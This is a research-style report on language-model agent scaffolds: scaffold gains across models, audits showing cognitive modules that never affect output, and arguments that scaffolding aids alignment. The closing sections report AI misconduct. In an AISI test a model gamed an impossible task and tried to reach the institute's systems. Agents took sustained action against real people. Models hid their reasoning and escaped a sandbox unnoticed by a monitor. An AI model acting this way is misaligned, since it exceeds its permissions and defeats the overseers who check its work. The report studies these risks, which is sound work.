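*YouRA*'s losses, averaged over the four components, were 1.41 points with Sonnet 4.5, 1.14 with Opus 4.5 and 0.64 with Sonnet 4.6, the newest model. Three models and ten topics are too few to establish a trend, but there is reason to expect one because, as with self-correction, a stronger model leaves the scaffold fewer failures to fix and more successes that it could turn into failures.

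If a scaffold fixes half of a model's failures and spoils 5% of its successes, a model that succeeds half the time gains 22.5 percentage points, while one that already succeeds 90% of the time gains only 0.5. By this reasoning, gains shrink when a test becomes easy for the model and may return when the tasks get harder.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports a similar result. In it, strong models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, to use on tests of reasoning about other people's minds. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.489 without a scaffold, 0.764 on average with one, and 0.912 with the best one. All 72 runs with scaffolds scored higher than the model did without one. When the model receiving the scaffold was stronger, it had less room to improve, and the scaffold had to intervene more selectively to avoid spoiling correct answers.

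The most direct test found no steady decline in the effect of scaffold choice as models got stronger. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was ReAct, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before acting. Before the test, Starace had predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models.

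For Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst scaffolds were 3 percentage points apart on the easier questions but 28 points apart on the harder ones. The gap on the harder questions was 22 points for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. The contrast between easy and hard questions fits that explanation, but the differences between models don't match their relative strength.

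There are several reasons to be cautious about the 28-point gap. It excludes attempts that a software fault had ruined, and counting those as wrong halves it to 14 points. ReAct also had a web browser instead of the search tool that the other two scaffolds had. For Opus and Sonnet, the large gap on harder questions was between ReAct and the other two scaffolds, so the tools may explain part of it. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and a written plan may help less when a model can already think at length before it acts.

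Training on the task itself can also make a model stronger, and it can make a scaffold less useful. Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on simulated delivery work and then added scaffolds. One version learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, while another also had to summarise its history every eight actions and work from the summary. The table gives hourly profit.

| Scaffold | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with summaries |
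|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple memory | −3.07 | 5.80 | 5.48 |
| ReAct with layered memory | 2.90 | 4.03 | 7.07 |
| ReAct with a running list of tips | −2.89 | 5.02 | 8.27 |

Compared with simple memory, ReAct with layered memory raised the original model's profit by about 6 but lowered the profit of the model with ordinary training by 1.8. The model trained with summaries benefited from both elaborate scaffolds. Chen and colleagues argue that a model learns to rely on the format of its training prompts, so a scaffold added afterwards can disrupt its performance. The table has no margins of error, but the explanation is reasonable, and it is a reason to retest a scaffold whenever the model changes.

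Scaffolding can also make up for a weaker model. In the same delivery study, smaller models with well-matched memory and reasoning came close to stronger ones. Replacing simple memory with layered memory helped GPT-5 mini both with ReAct and when it wrote a plan before acting. With planning, its hourly profit rose from 6.18 to 26.78.

### Minimal and elaborate scaffolds

Repairing software is the clearest case of a simple scaffold doing well. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites a success rate of about 74% for mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software. Its scaffold is deliberately minimal. Starace cites a 2025 forecast by Pimpale and colleagues in which the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of these problems with little work on the scaffold and prompts, and 62.2% with a lot. A newer model with a minimal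 scaffold therefore beat an older one with a carefully built scaffold, but this doesn't show how much an elaborate scaffold would add to the newer model.

Elaborate scaffolds brought no gain in a test that held the model fixed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) used this measure to compare its default scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. One default scaffold is ReAct, and the other, Triframe, adds advice before each action. Claude Code did no better than the default with Opus 4.5, and Codex did no better with GPT-5.

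Results differ on other tasks. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, switching Opus 4.5 from the benchmark's standard scaffold to Claude Code nearly doubled its accuracy. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also found tentative evidence that scaffolds built for a specific benchmark can beat Claude Code. They measured most effects against the standard scaffold of HAL, a leaderboard for agents. A scaffold can look valuable simply because the baseline is weak, and they warn that another baseline would give different results.

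*Harness Engineering* offers a hypothesis that would fit much of this evidence. Under this hypothesis, an agent needs a loop and some way to act, and a few basic parts, such as a command line, file access and a page of project notes, bring large early gains. Further work on the scaffold then does little to raise the completion rate and mainly improves safety, ease of use and the ability to add features. The study presents this as an idea to test and predicts that the point where gains level off will differ between tasks and models.

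## How faithfully are the cited theories implemented?

No study has measured what share of published agents faithfully implement the theories they cite. The most developed designs implement part of a mechanism from the older theories, but rarely all of it. When researchers traced one program module by module, most of its psychological modules had no effect on the output.

An agent can depart from the theory it cites in the paper's account of the theory, in the design, or in the code. For example, a paper about an agent with a global workspace may misdescribe Baars's theory, perhaps by leaving out the competition for entry. Or the paper may describe the theory correctly but propose a design that copies every message to every module, with no competition. Or the design may include a competition, but the code picks the winner without reading the messages. Comparing the paper with the psychological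 literature can reveal the first fault, comparing the design with the theory can reveal the second, and tracing what the code does can reveal the third. None of these checks shows whether the component is useful, since a component can help without working as its theory says.

### Do papers represent the theory correctly?

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Incomplete Bridge*, examined how research on language models cites psychology. They started with 25,843 papers from seven leading AI venues, nearly all from 2023 and 2024, and kept the 3,962 that mentioned language models in the title or abstract. About a quarter of those (1,006) cited at least one work that the database Semantic Scholar classifies as psychology but not computer science. Together they cited 2,544 such works.

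Four of the ten most cited psychology works, including Jacob Cohen's 1960 paper on calculating agreement between two raters, are about measurement rather than psychological theory. Among theories, dual-process theories were cited most, with 434 citations, followed by theory of mind with 309. These counts are approximate because GPT-4.1 classified the psychology papers by theory from their titles and abstracts.

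Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. Jiang and colleagues used it as a case study of how AI papers use psychology and described four kinds of misuse.

Some papers use the concept of theory of mind too loosely. In the Sally-Anne test, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and a child has to predict where Sally will look for it. This requires understanding that Sally has a false belief about the world. The ice cream van test is about a false belief about what someone else believes. Psychologists distinguish between these two kinds of false belief, but some AI papers treat the tests as equivalent. Others cite studies of emotion recognition as if they were about theory of mind, although a person can see that a face is angry without working out what the angry person believes.

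Many papers also cite a few famous studies, such as one from 1978 on chimpanzees and one from 1985 on autistic children, and overlook more suitable work. For a paper on how a model's abilities develop during training, Jiang and colleagues suggest a 2004 study of the order in which children acquire different parts of theory of mind.

A more serious misuse is to draw conclusions that the cited study doesn't support. Activity in a brain region may show that the region takes part in a task, but not how the person behaves around others. Some papers cite children's eye movements to suggest that language models might have an implicit theory of mind, without mentioning that psychologists disagree about what those movements mean. Many AI researchers also rely on other AI papers for their account of a theory instead of the original studies, so an early misreading can spread.

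The study doesn't count how many papers made these mistakes. It usually refers to those papers only as "some" research, which makes its judgements hard to check. The four kinds of mistake also differ in how much they matter for fidelity. A paper that cites only famous studies or relies on second-hand summaries is more likely to contain errors, but it may still describe the theory correctly.

The case study also covers testing models more than building agents. Much of the theory-of-mind research in it uses psychological tests to evaluate a model, although some researchers use the theory to design systems of several agents. Jiang and colleagues' broader criticism applies more directly to agents. They argue that AI researchers tend to reduce a theory to whatever is easy to compute. Their example is treating beliefs and desires as fixed data points, when psychologists see the attribution of mental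 states as uncertain and dependent on context.

Researchers who build systems don't agree on terms either. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 36 architectures that keep a record of their own thinking. Many designers had taken ideas directly from human psychology instead of building on earlier architectures, and the field had no shared standards or benchmarks. Some researchers use "introspection" and "reflection" interchangeably, while others use one term for different things.

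A design can therefore satisfy one definition of metacognition and fail another. Nolte and colleagues call a system metacognitive if it uses a model of itself in its interaction with itself. By that definition, even an accurate confidence score is not metacognition if no part of the system uses it.

### Does the design contain the mechanism?

Fan and Lan compared modern agents with ten older cognitive architectures, including ACT-R, Soar, LIDA and BDI. They described each mechanism in the older architectures as a chain linking the information it uses, what triggers it, what it changes and what the system learns from the result. They looked for the same chains in eight general agent frameworks and 42 more specialised systems, and graded each match from D0 to D4. The table applies these grades to the agent that intends to deliver medicine to a clinic.

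| Grade | What the design has | Example: an intention to deliver medicine |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | A similar idea or label | The documentation mentions "intentions" |
| D1 | A function with a similar role | The model can call a function to set an intention |
| D2 | Stored information with a matching structure | The scaffold keeps a record of the goal and the plan |
| D3 | A trigger that makes the program act on that information | When a better-paid job comes in, the program checks the record and rejects the job |
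| D4 | Control that learns from results | Late deliveries change the rule for when to reconsider |

Fidelity depends heavily on the step from D2 to D3. At D2 the intention is a record that the model may follow or ignore, while at D3 the program enforces it. Fan and Lan think designs often stop at D2 because nothing makes the agent act on the stored information, not because the information has the wrong structure. The belief, desire and intention fields in the SocaSim simulation would probably reach D2 at most, since the program doesn't make an agent follow what it wrote there.

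A separate code, from E1 to E4, records how the design relates to the older architecture. The designers may cite it, reproduce its structure, solve the same problem in another way, or arrive at something that only looks similar. This code is independent of depth. Designers may cite BDI but implement only a function for setting intentions, or they may build a large part of an old theory's mechanism without ever mentioning the theory.

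Fan and Lan also use four tests to rule out superficial matches:

- A message bus, which carries messages between modules, isn't a global workspace unless the messages compete for limited space and the winner goes out to all the modules.
- A checkpoint, or saved copy of the agent's state, isn't a Soar impasse unless a particular type of failure opens a separate sub-problem.
- Handing a task to another agent isn't a BDI intention unless there is a lasting commitment and a rule for reconsidering it.
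- A guardrail, which blocks certain actions, isn't metacognition of the kind in MIDCA unless it diagnoses the problem and can change the method of reasoning.

MAP's monitor for the Tower of Hanoi is a guardrail by the last test, because it can block a move but can't change the planning method.

Nine of the ten older architectures had at least one modern counterpart at D3 or D4. The exception was Hearsay-II, whose closest counterparts reached D2. In Hearsay-II, specialist modules add to a shared partial solution, and a scheduler picks which module runs next.

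Even the closest counterparts usually lack something central to the original. Global Workspace Agents has a limited workspace, a selection step and a broadcast, but unlike LIDA, it doesn't learn from results which content to let in. DyLAN learns what to let in, but it chooses among whole agents instead of pieces of content. The best BDI designs keep explicit beliefs, goals and plans and act on them, but none has general rules for continuing, suspending, delegating and abandoning an intention. MIDCA's counterparts change their methods only between trials, not in the middle of a task as MIDCA can. Several systems learn which memories to keep, but none has ACT-R's link between how active a memory is, how long it takes to retrieve and which action is worth taking.

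GraSP, which manages an agent's stored skills, came closest to a complete match. It estimates whether a skill will work, checks each step, makes limited repairs and plans again if the repairs fail. Fan and Lan had listed this combination as missing from modern agents, but removed it from the list after finding GraSP. They don't claim that GraSP was derived from the older architecture it resembles.

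D4 thus means that one mechanism learns from experience, not that the whole design is faithful. The grades are also provisional, because a single coder assigned them and nobody has independently checked them yet. A second coder might well disagree about Reflexion, which gets D4 as a counterpart to Soar's learning from impasses. Under the scale, stored text qualifies for D4 only if it changes the agent's policy. Reflexion adds its stored notes to the next prompt but leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the grade depends on whether the prompt counts as part of the policy.

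The review is also a poor guide to the typical agent. Fan and Lan included a system only if its paper described a mechanism in enough detail to code, which excludes designs that take little from a theory beyond its name. They reported the deepest case they found for each theory, and they say the results are not an estimate of how common such designs are. The mechanism grades are also based mainly on the papers' descriptions, so a D4 design could still have a fault in its code.

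### Does agent memory work like human memory?

People partly reconstruct an event when they recall it, using fragments, general knowledge and whatever prompted the memory, and their account can change from one telling to the next. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported that English readers who retold a Native American story from memory turned its canoes into boats and left out parts that made little sense to them.

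Unlike human memory, an agent's episodic store usually returns the same words each time it retrieves a record, although the scaffold may have summarised the event when writing it. Some designers want this. *MemMachine* (2026) presents a memory system that keeps each turn of a conversation as a separate episode, with its time, participants and session. The agent goes back to this raw record to check what a user said or what evidence supported a decision. Human-like reconstruction would be a defect in such a system because it could change the evidence.

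*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that episodic stores typically fail by accumulating entries indiscriminately. It also points out that the typical log keeps the text of an event but not its source, its time or how far to trust it. Such a log is less useful, and it also lacks the time and context that Tulving's distinction between episodic and semantic memory depends on.

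Some designers add forgetting on purpose. Hu and colleagues describe systems that discard the oldest records, the least used ones or those that a model judges unimportant. Two systems imitate human forgetting by replacing a random share of the stored tokens, $K/N$, at each update. The share of an old record that survives $t$ updates is then, on average,

$$\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)^t$$

If each update replaces 10% of the store, about 48% of a record is left after seven updates and 23% after 14. This is exponential decay, which halves a memory at equal intervals. Generative Agents used the same kind of curve for recency. In ACT-R, the contribution of a single use falls as $t^{-0.5}$. It halves between one hour and four hours, but doesn't halve again until 16 hours, so old memories fade more and more slowly. A designer trying to copy human forgetting can therefore end up with a different curve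 from the one in a leading model of human memory.

Forgetting also has practical drawbacks. Hu and colleagues warn that deleting memories the agent hasn't used recently can remove rare but essential knowledge. Many systems therefore avoid deleting certain memories when storage is cheap.

Ji, Li and Hooi (2026), in *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved*, base their design on the idea of reconstruction. Their system, MRAgent, stores events and facts in a network. Keywords, called cues, lead to each item through short tags that describe the connection. An ordinary memory system chooses records from the question alone. MRAgent chooses each one in light of what it has already found:

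$$v^{(t)} = \pi\big(x, S^{(t-1)}\big), \qquad S^{(t)} = S^{(t-1)} \cup \{v^{(t)}\}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $v^{(t)}$ is the item chosen at step $t$, and $S^{(t)}$ is all the evidence so far. In one example, the question depends on what Caroline was doing around the time of Nate's video game tournament. A search for the tournament returns many records about Nate and none about Caroline. MRAgent infers from these records that the relevant month is July, then uses July as a new cue to find Caroline's activity.

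MRAgent scored up to 23% higher than strong alternatives on LoCoMo and LongMemEval. It also resembles one part of human recall, in which one remembered detail brings back another. But its equations describe a step-by-step search that adds stored items to the evidence. No step rewrites an item or fills a gap with a plausible guess, so MRAgent leaves out the reconstruction that Bartlett observed. The language model may embellish when it writes the final answer, but so may any agent that reads retrieved text.

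### Does the code run the mechanism?

In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the code of a language model agent whose documentation claims 25 cognitive mechanisms, including a global workspace, theory of mind and causal reasoning. For each module, they checked what it computes, whether it uses a real algorithm or a stand-in such as a fixed table, whether its result reaches any output, and what side effects it has. A result counted as reaching an output only if it could change what the program did or returned.

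In 18 of the 25 modules, the result never reached any output. Four more produced only decorative text or unused data. Of the other three, one discarded the results of a real computation, one reported success for actions it hadn't carried out, and one called the language model but ignored seven results it had computed beforehand. None of the 25 affected which steps the program took.

The global workspace module is an example of an inert component, because it has no real competition between contents. Lines 153 to 251 should judge how important each module's content is, but they assign fixed scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 without reading it. The program then calculates a "consciousness score" using only whether each of these scores is at least 0.6. Chen and colleagues tried 200 different sets of module contents, and the consciousness score was 0.3867 every time.

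The causal reasoning module fails in several places. It uses a fixed table of causal strengths (lines 269 to 275). The function that should predict the effects of an intervention returns an empty result (lines 482 to 485). The module also uses the sign of the correlation between two variables to determine which is the cause (lines 530 to 534), which can't work because a correlation has the same sign in both directions.

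Tests confirmed this reading of the code. On artificial examples split evenly between the two causal directions, the module got the direction right 50% of the time, which is chance. In all three test cases where a confounding factor produced the association between two variables, it reported a direct causal link with a confidence of at least 0.91.

Chen and colleagues ran such tests on 11 of the modules and on one module from another program. They wrote down 61 criteria before collecting the test data. The results confirmed 53 and contradicted five, while two were partly decided and one was ambiguous. The high success rate is not very surprising, because the researchers had already read the code and most of the faults were visible there. But the tests show that they had read it correctly, since no module that looked dead turned out to work. The table gives some of the other results.

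| Module | What the name implies | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | The agent reduces its "free energy", roughly the mismatch between what it expects and what it observes | Free energy didn't change over 200 cycles |
| Holographic memory | Items with similar meanings have similar codes | The module found the right synonym 5% of the time, no better than chance |
| Dopamine system | The agent learns to predict rewards | The predictions grew without limit, to more than $10^{232}$ |
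| Thalamic filter | Signals pass through to four connected modules | It never called any of the four |
| Attention competition | Processes share a limited budget | The total exceeded the budget in all 100 trials |

Ordinary software tools can miss these faults. For example, another module is supposed to broadcast messages between two simulated brain hemispheres, but its broadcast function is empty. A tool that looks for unreachable code will pass the function because the program can call it, and a tool that records which functions run will list it as active. The global workspace also runs, and only a check of what it reads shows that it ignores the other modules.

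An ablation wouldn't be enough to identify such components either, since removing a working component can also leave the score unchanged. Even a component whose output is useless can have side effects. The holographic memory module resets the random number generator that the whole program shares, and this changed the output of unrelated code in every test run. Removing such a module could change an agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to memory.

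### What repairs can and can't fix

Chen and colleagues repaired two of the modules to check that their method could tell broken mechanisms from missing ones. One was a "least-action" planner that couldn't solve the example in its own documentation. Among other faults, it compared a plan's cost with a limit on the number of steps, which is a different quantity. The original planner solved one of 36 test tasks. Correcting four faults raised this to 23, and correcting a fifth raised it to 36. The researchers had predicted that the first four corrections would be enough, and reported that they weren't.

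The repaired planner is still not a least-action planner. In physics, the principle of least action uses a quantity called action to pick out the path a system takes. The planner calculates a term called "action", but its search never uses it. The repairs made the planner useful but didn't change this. Chen and colleagues also wrote the 36 tasks themselves, and the tasks measured the planner's success, not the whole agent's.

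The other repair connected a part of a controller whose results the program had been computing and then discarding. This cut the controller's error by 52%, but in a single run and on a task the researchers had chosen to suit the mechanism. Both repaired modules already contained a real algorithm, but the causal reasoning module has none, so someone would have to write it from scratch.

A second program, Aura, shows how a sound implementation can fail. It has 41 modules based on theories of consciousness, and Chen and colleagues tested the one for integrated information theory. This theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to $\phi$, a measure of how far a system works as a whole rather than as separate parts. Aura does calculate an approximation of $\phi$, and it compares the result with values from shuffled data to check that the integration isn't just noise.

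In the test, Aura never applied that check. The program looked for the necessary data in a list that covered only two of its four possible sources, and the source it had selected wasn't one of them. It therefore gave random noise a $\phi$ of 0.42 to 0.46 and classified the noise as an integrated system. When the researchers ran the check separately, it correctly rejected the noise and accepted data with strong internal connections. Aura might have selected another source on the Apple hardware it was written for, but the list would still omit two of the four.

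The audit is strong evidence about the first program but weak evidence about agents in general. Chen and colleagues didn't choose that program at random, and they don't name it, which makes their findings harder to check. Language model agents initially read the code, and nobody measured how reliable their verdicts were. The researchers archived the line numbers behind each verdict, but 14 of the 25 modules had no further test.

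### Code that never existed

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Testability Gap*, looked at many more programs in much less depth. They took the 59 most popular Python projects they could find on GitHub that describe themselves as cognitive architectures. They checked whether the Python files mentioned in each project's main documentation exist, but did not run the code.

Thirteen projects (22%) didn't refer to any code files, so there was nothing to check. In 21 (36%), every reference led to a real file. The other 25 (42%) had at least one dead reference. Among these, the median share of dead references was 8%, and the highest was nearly 80%.

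Documentation often falls out of date when developers delete or rename files, so Chen and colleagues searched the projects' histories for the 186 missing files. Of these, 159 (85.5%) had never existed in any visible version, and the other 27 had existed and later disappeared. They conclude that developers had described planned modules as if they were already there. One project accounts for 66 of the 159, but the share is still 77.5% without it. In 18 of the 25 projects, none of the missing files had ever existed.

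These figures don't show how many projects misrepresent a theory. The true share of projects with a missing or inert mechanism could be lower than 42%, because a missing file may be an example script rather than a cognitive module, and a few of the references were only placeholders, such as "path/to/demo.py". It could also be higher, because a file can exist and still do nothing, as the audit showed.

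Several of the researchers' predictions failed. They expected at least half of the projects to have dead references, with a median above zero, but the share was 42% and the median was zero. This result depends on counting the 13 projects without code references as having no dead ones. Without those projects, the share would have been 25 of 46, or 54%, and the prediction would have passed. The researchers chose how to count these projects before scoring the predictions, and they report both results.

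They had also expected projects with more psychological vocabulary in their documentation to have more dead references, but found no such relationship (correlation −0.10). Popularity made no difference either. The third failed prediction was that older architectures would have significantly fewer dead references. None of the five compared, including Soar and ACT-R, had any, but with such a small group the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.059).

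Of the 59 projects, only Aura included tests that could disprove its own claims about the mind. Those tests allowed outsiders to show that its measure of $\phi$ accepted noise. A project with no such tests and no references to its code might have the same fault without anyone noticing.

The same four researchers at the Shenyang Institute of Technology wrote the audit and the census, so neither study independently confirms the other. The audit traced code to see whether it affects the output, while the census checked only whether files exist, so the audit's figure of 18 in 25 doesn't necessarily apply to the other projects. Testing whether it does would require other researchers to trace the code of a random sample of agents.

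## Why might scaffolding make an agent better aligned?

The main argument is that a scaffold can store an agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary text, which people can write, read and correct. This makes it easier to give an agent a goal. It is much less certain that the text controls what the agent does, and tests from 2026 have weakened the assumption that people can follow a capable model's reasoning by reading it.

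### Goals in plain language

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) give the best-known version of this argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Their main example is Generative Agents, whose characters store observations and plans as sentences. The argument works even if such agents only behave as though they had beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design eases three problems.

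A language agent might avoid reward misspecification, in which the numerical score used in training doesn't capture what the designer wants. Researchers tried to train an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, but it learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent would get the instruction in English, and a model like GPT-4 can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

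Scaffolding might also reduce goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent does well in training while pursuing the wrong goal. For example, one agent learned to open chests in an environment where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went on collecting them for their own sake. A language agent that knows what keys are for should stop collecting them once it has enough to open the chests.

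Scaffolding may also make an agent easier to interpret. Nobody can read a neural network's reasons from its weights, whereas a language agent's goals and plans are stored as sentences in a file. The model that writes those sentences is still opaque, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that people explain each other's actions by citing reasons, without examining neurons.

They also estimate how much this matters, starting from a 2021 analysis by Joseph Carlsmith. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean AI that can pursue complex long-term plans with a wide range of goals. Carlsmith's estimates, each conditional on the ones before, are that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones (0.4), that some systems will then seek power (0.65), that this will permanently disempower humanity (0.4), and that the result will be an existential catastrophe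 (0.95). Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third figures by ten and the second by two:

$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 0.04 \times 0.325 \times 0.04 \times 0.95 \approx 0.0005$$

The risk falls from 10% to 0.05%. With smaller reductions, of a half and a quarter, it falls to 1.9%. These figures illustrate a judgement, and the reductions don't come from experiments. The reductions all depend on the same assumptions about the agent's text. If there is a one-in-five chance that those assumptions are false and the risk stays at 10%, the overall estimate is about 2% even with the larger reductions, and nearly all of that comes from the case where the assumptions are false.

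The argument covers only the loss of human control, as Kirk-Giannini stressed in a reply to Yum, a critic who worried about misuse. An agent that readily takes its goals from text may also take them from a criminal.

### Do the stated goals drive behaviour?

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent's goals are stated in text.
2. The stated goals drive the agent's behaviour.
3. People can read the agent's goals, beliefs and plans, and can correct them.
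4. All of this remains true as agents become more capable.

If they hold, a language agent should be easier to align than an agent whose goals exist only in its weights.

A user's written instruction rarely includes everything the user wants. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) once gave a model a computer security task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. AISI reports that the model tried to cheat so persistently that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. Giving a task in words evidently doesn't rule out shortcuts like the Lego agent's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest adding constraints in plain language, such as "Do not harm humans", but a constraint helps only if the agent follows it.

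The main objection is that the model's weights carry dispositions of their own. Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who has written a series of forum posts on aligning language model agents, argues in *System 2 Alignment* (2025) that an agent has explicit goals from its prompts, but also habits and implicit goals from every stage of the model's training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves note that models trained on human approval sometimes learn to deceive the people rating them. An agent built on such a model receives its task in English, but the numerical reward used in training still affects its behavior. If that reward was misspecified, the resulting problem is in the weights, where it is harder to see.

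Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model, "GPT-10", that has goals of its own and writes a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly serves those goals. They argue that the model wouldn't know its answers were driving an agent. They add that its weights don't change while the agent runs, so a long-term plot would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could find it.

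The first reply no longer fits most agents, because scaffolds routinely tell the model its goals, which tools it has and how to write commands, and developers train models on agent tasks. The point about memory is stronger, because a scheme carried out over many model calls needs a record somewhere. But a tendency to cut corners can affect each call separately without leaving a record.

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes an incident in AISI's own testing in which agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. They may have been pursuing the task too zealously or pursuing something else.

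A scaffold can keep reminding the model of its goals. AutoGPT, an early agent that set its own sub-goals, often got sidetracked or stuck in loops. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, Herd (2023) therefore proposes that the scaffold return alignment goals to the prompt often enough to guide the agent's behaviour.

### What if the goal component is inert?

Suppose an agent that delivers medicine keeps its goals in a file that the program never copies into the prompt. Let $g$ be the stored goal, $x$ everything else that affects the agent, and $a$ its next action. The file is inert if, for every alternative goal $g'$,

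$$P(a \mid x, g) = P(a \mid x, g')$$

The argument then fails at its second premise, so reading the file doesn't help predict what the agent will do, and editing it doesn't change the agent's behavior. An overseer who trusts the file may be worse off than one who has no file and watches the van. This problem has occurred in practice, in the audited program whose cognitive modules mostly had no effect on its output.

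An inert goal file, one that has no effect on what the agent does, can still be accurate. If the user's original message also names the clinic as the destination, the agent will drive there and the file will look correct. But if an overseer changes the destination in the file, the agent will still follow the message. Overseers can then read the agent's goal in the file but can't correct it there. An inert belief store has the same problem. An overseer might correct the entry that lists the bridge as open, while the model keeps relying on an old traffic report earlier in its prompt.

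We can test whether the stated goal governs the agent's choices by changing the goal and seeing whether the van goes somewhere else. The test has to include cases where the stated goal and the model's likely dispositions favour different actions, because a goal could govern routine deliveries but fail to govern the agent's choices when it can finish faster by breaking a rule.

### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

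A model can write a plausible justification that has little to do with its choice. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, in which a hint in the prompt pushed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards an answer. The models wrote arguments for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not very worried, because designers wouldn't give agents biased prompts and because GPT-4 didn't make the same mistake when they tried it. But agents can also read web pages and emails that designers don't control, and these can contain hints too. One model's success on similar prompts is also weak evidence about other models.

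Later researchers treated readable reasoning as useful but at risk. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call it a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitoring a model's reasoning was effective at detecting misbehaviour, but warned that changes in training or further scaling might undermine it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

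By December 2026 the warning had largely come true. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is based on their work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

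In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. In a second test, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words, and the test doesn't show how often models do it without being told.

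The third test examined whether watching an agent's actions could make up for not reading its reasoning. Models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, which restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

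These results partly reverse OpenAI's earlier finding that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their written reasoning contained, which OpenAI took as good news for monitoring. Larger models had somewhat more control, while further training and longer thinking reduced it. If models also keep getting better at unwritten reasoning, more capable ones may do more of their thinking unseen. In its documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

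The premise that reading and correcting will keep working as agents improve is thus the weakest of the four. To protect it, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested keeping a model like GPT-4 for the reasoning and improving only the agent's memory, speed and tools, but developers built much stronger models instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggested having GPT-4 grade a stronger model's plans for danger. This is still possible, but GPT-4 can judge only what the plans contain.

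One advantage of scaffolding is that text is often the only thing passed between calls, so it has to carry the information the next step needs, whereas the written reasoning within a single call may play no part in producing the answer. Herd suggests giving the model smaller pieces of a problem, partly for this reason, since a model can work out less unseen when each piece is smaller. But a model that can solve mathematics that would take a student 40 minutes, without writing out any steps, would need very small pieces, and every extra call costs money. The text between calls could also carry a hidden code. Herd thinks training is more likely to add hidden information to an honest description than to make a harmful plan read like a helpful one, but this is a conjecture.

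### Reviewing plans before action

In Herd's main proposal, from *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (2023), the scaffold sends each plan to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the discussion that led to it. Scripted prompts direct the copy to consider how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be. Other copies estimate how likely each bad outcome is, and the program averages their answers. If the result is too high, the scaffold has the plan revised or refers it to a person. People therefore don't have to read everything, which would be hopeless if an agent makes thousands of model calls for one plan.

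Using a fresh copy of the model to review a plan matters because a model that has just reasoned its way to a plan will probably approve it. Herd compares the reviewer to a new person checking a committee's decision. The review should also be easy to adopt, since developers already want to know whether a plan will work and can check for harm at the same time. Herd's *System 2 Alignment* extends the review to every tool call and every change to the agent's goals or memory, with more scrutiny for more important decisions.

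This gives the scaffold what many self-monitoring components lack, a result that can stop an action. The weakness is that the reviewer has the same faults as the planner. Suppose a share $h$ of plans are harmful and a share $s$ of those come from a blind spot that every copy of the model has. Each reviewer misses a share $m$ of the rest, independently, and any of $k$ reviewers can veto a plan. The share of all plans that are harmful and get through is

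$$h\,[\,s + (1-s)\,m^k\,]$$

With invented values of $h = 1\%$, $s = 50\%$ and $m = 10\%$, one reviewer lets through 0.55% and three let through just over 0.5%. Adding more copies cannot bring the figure below 0.5%.

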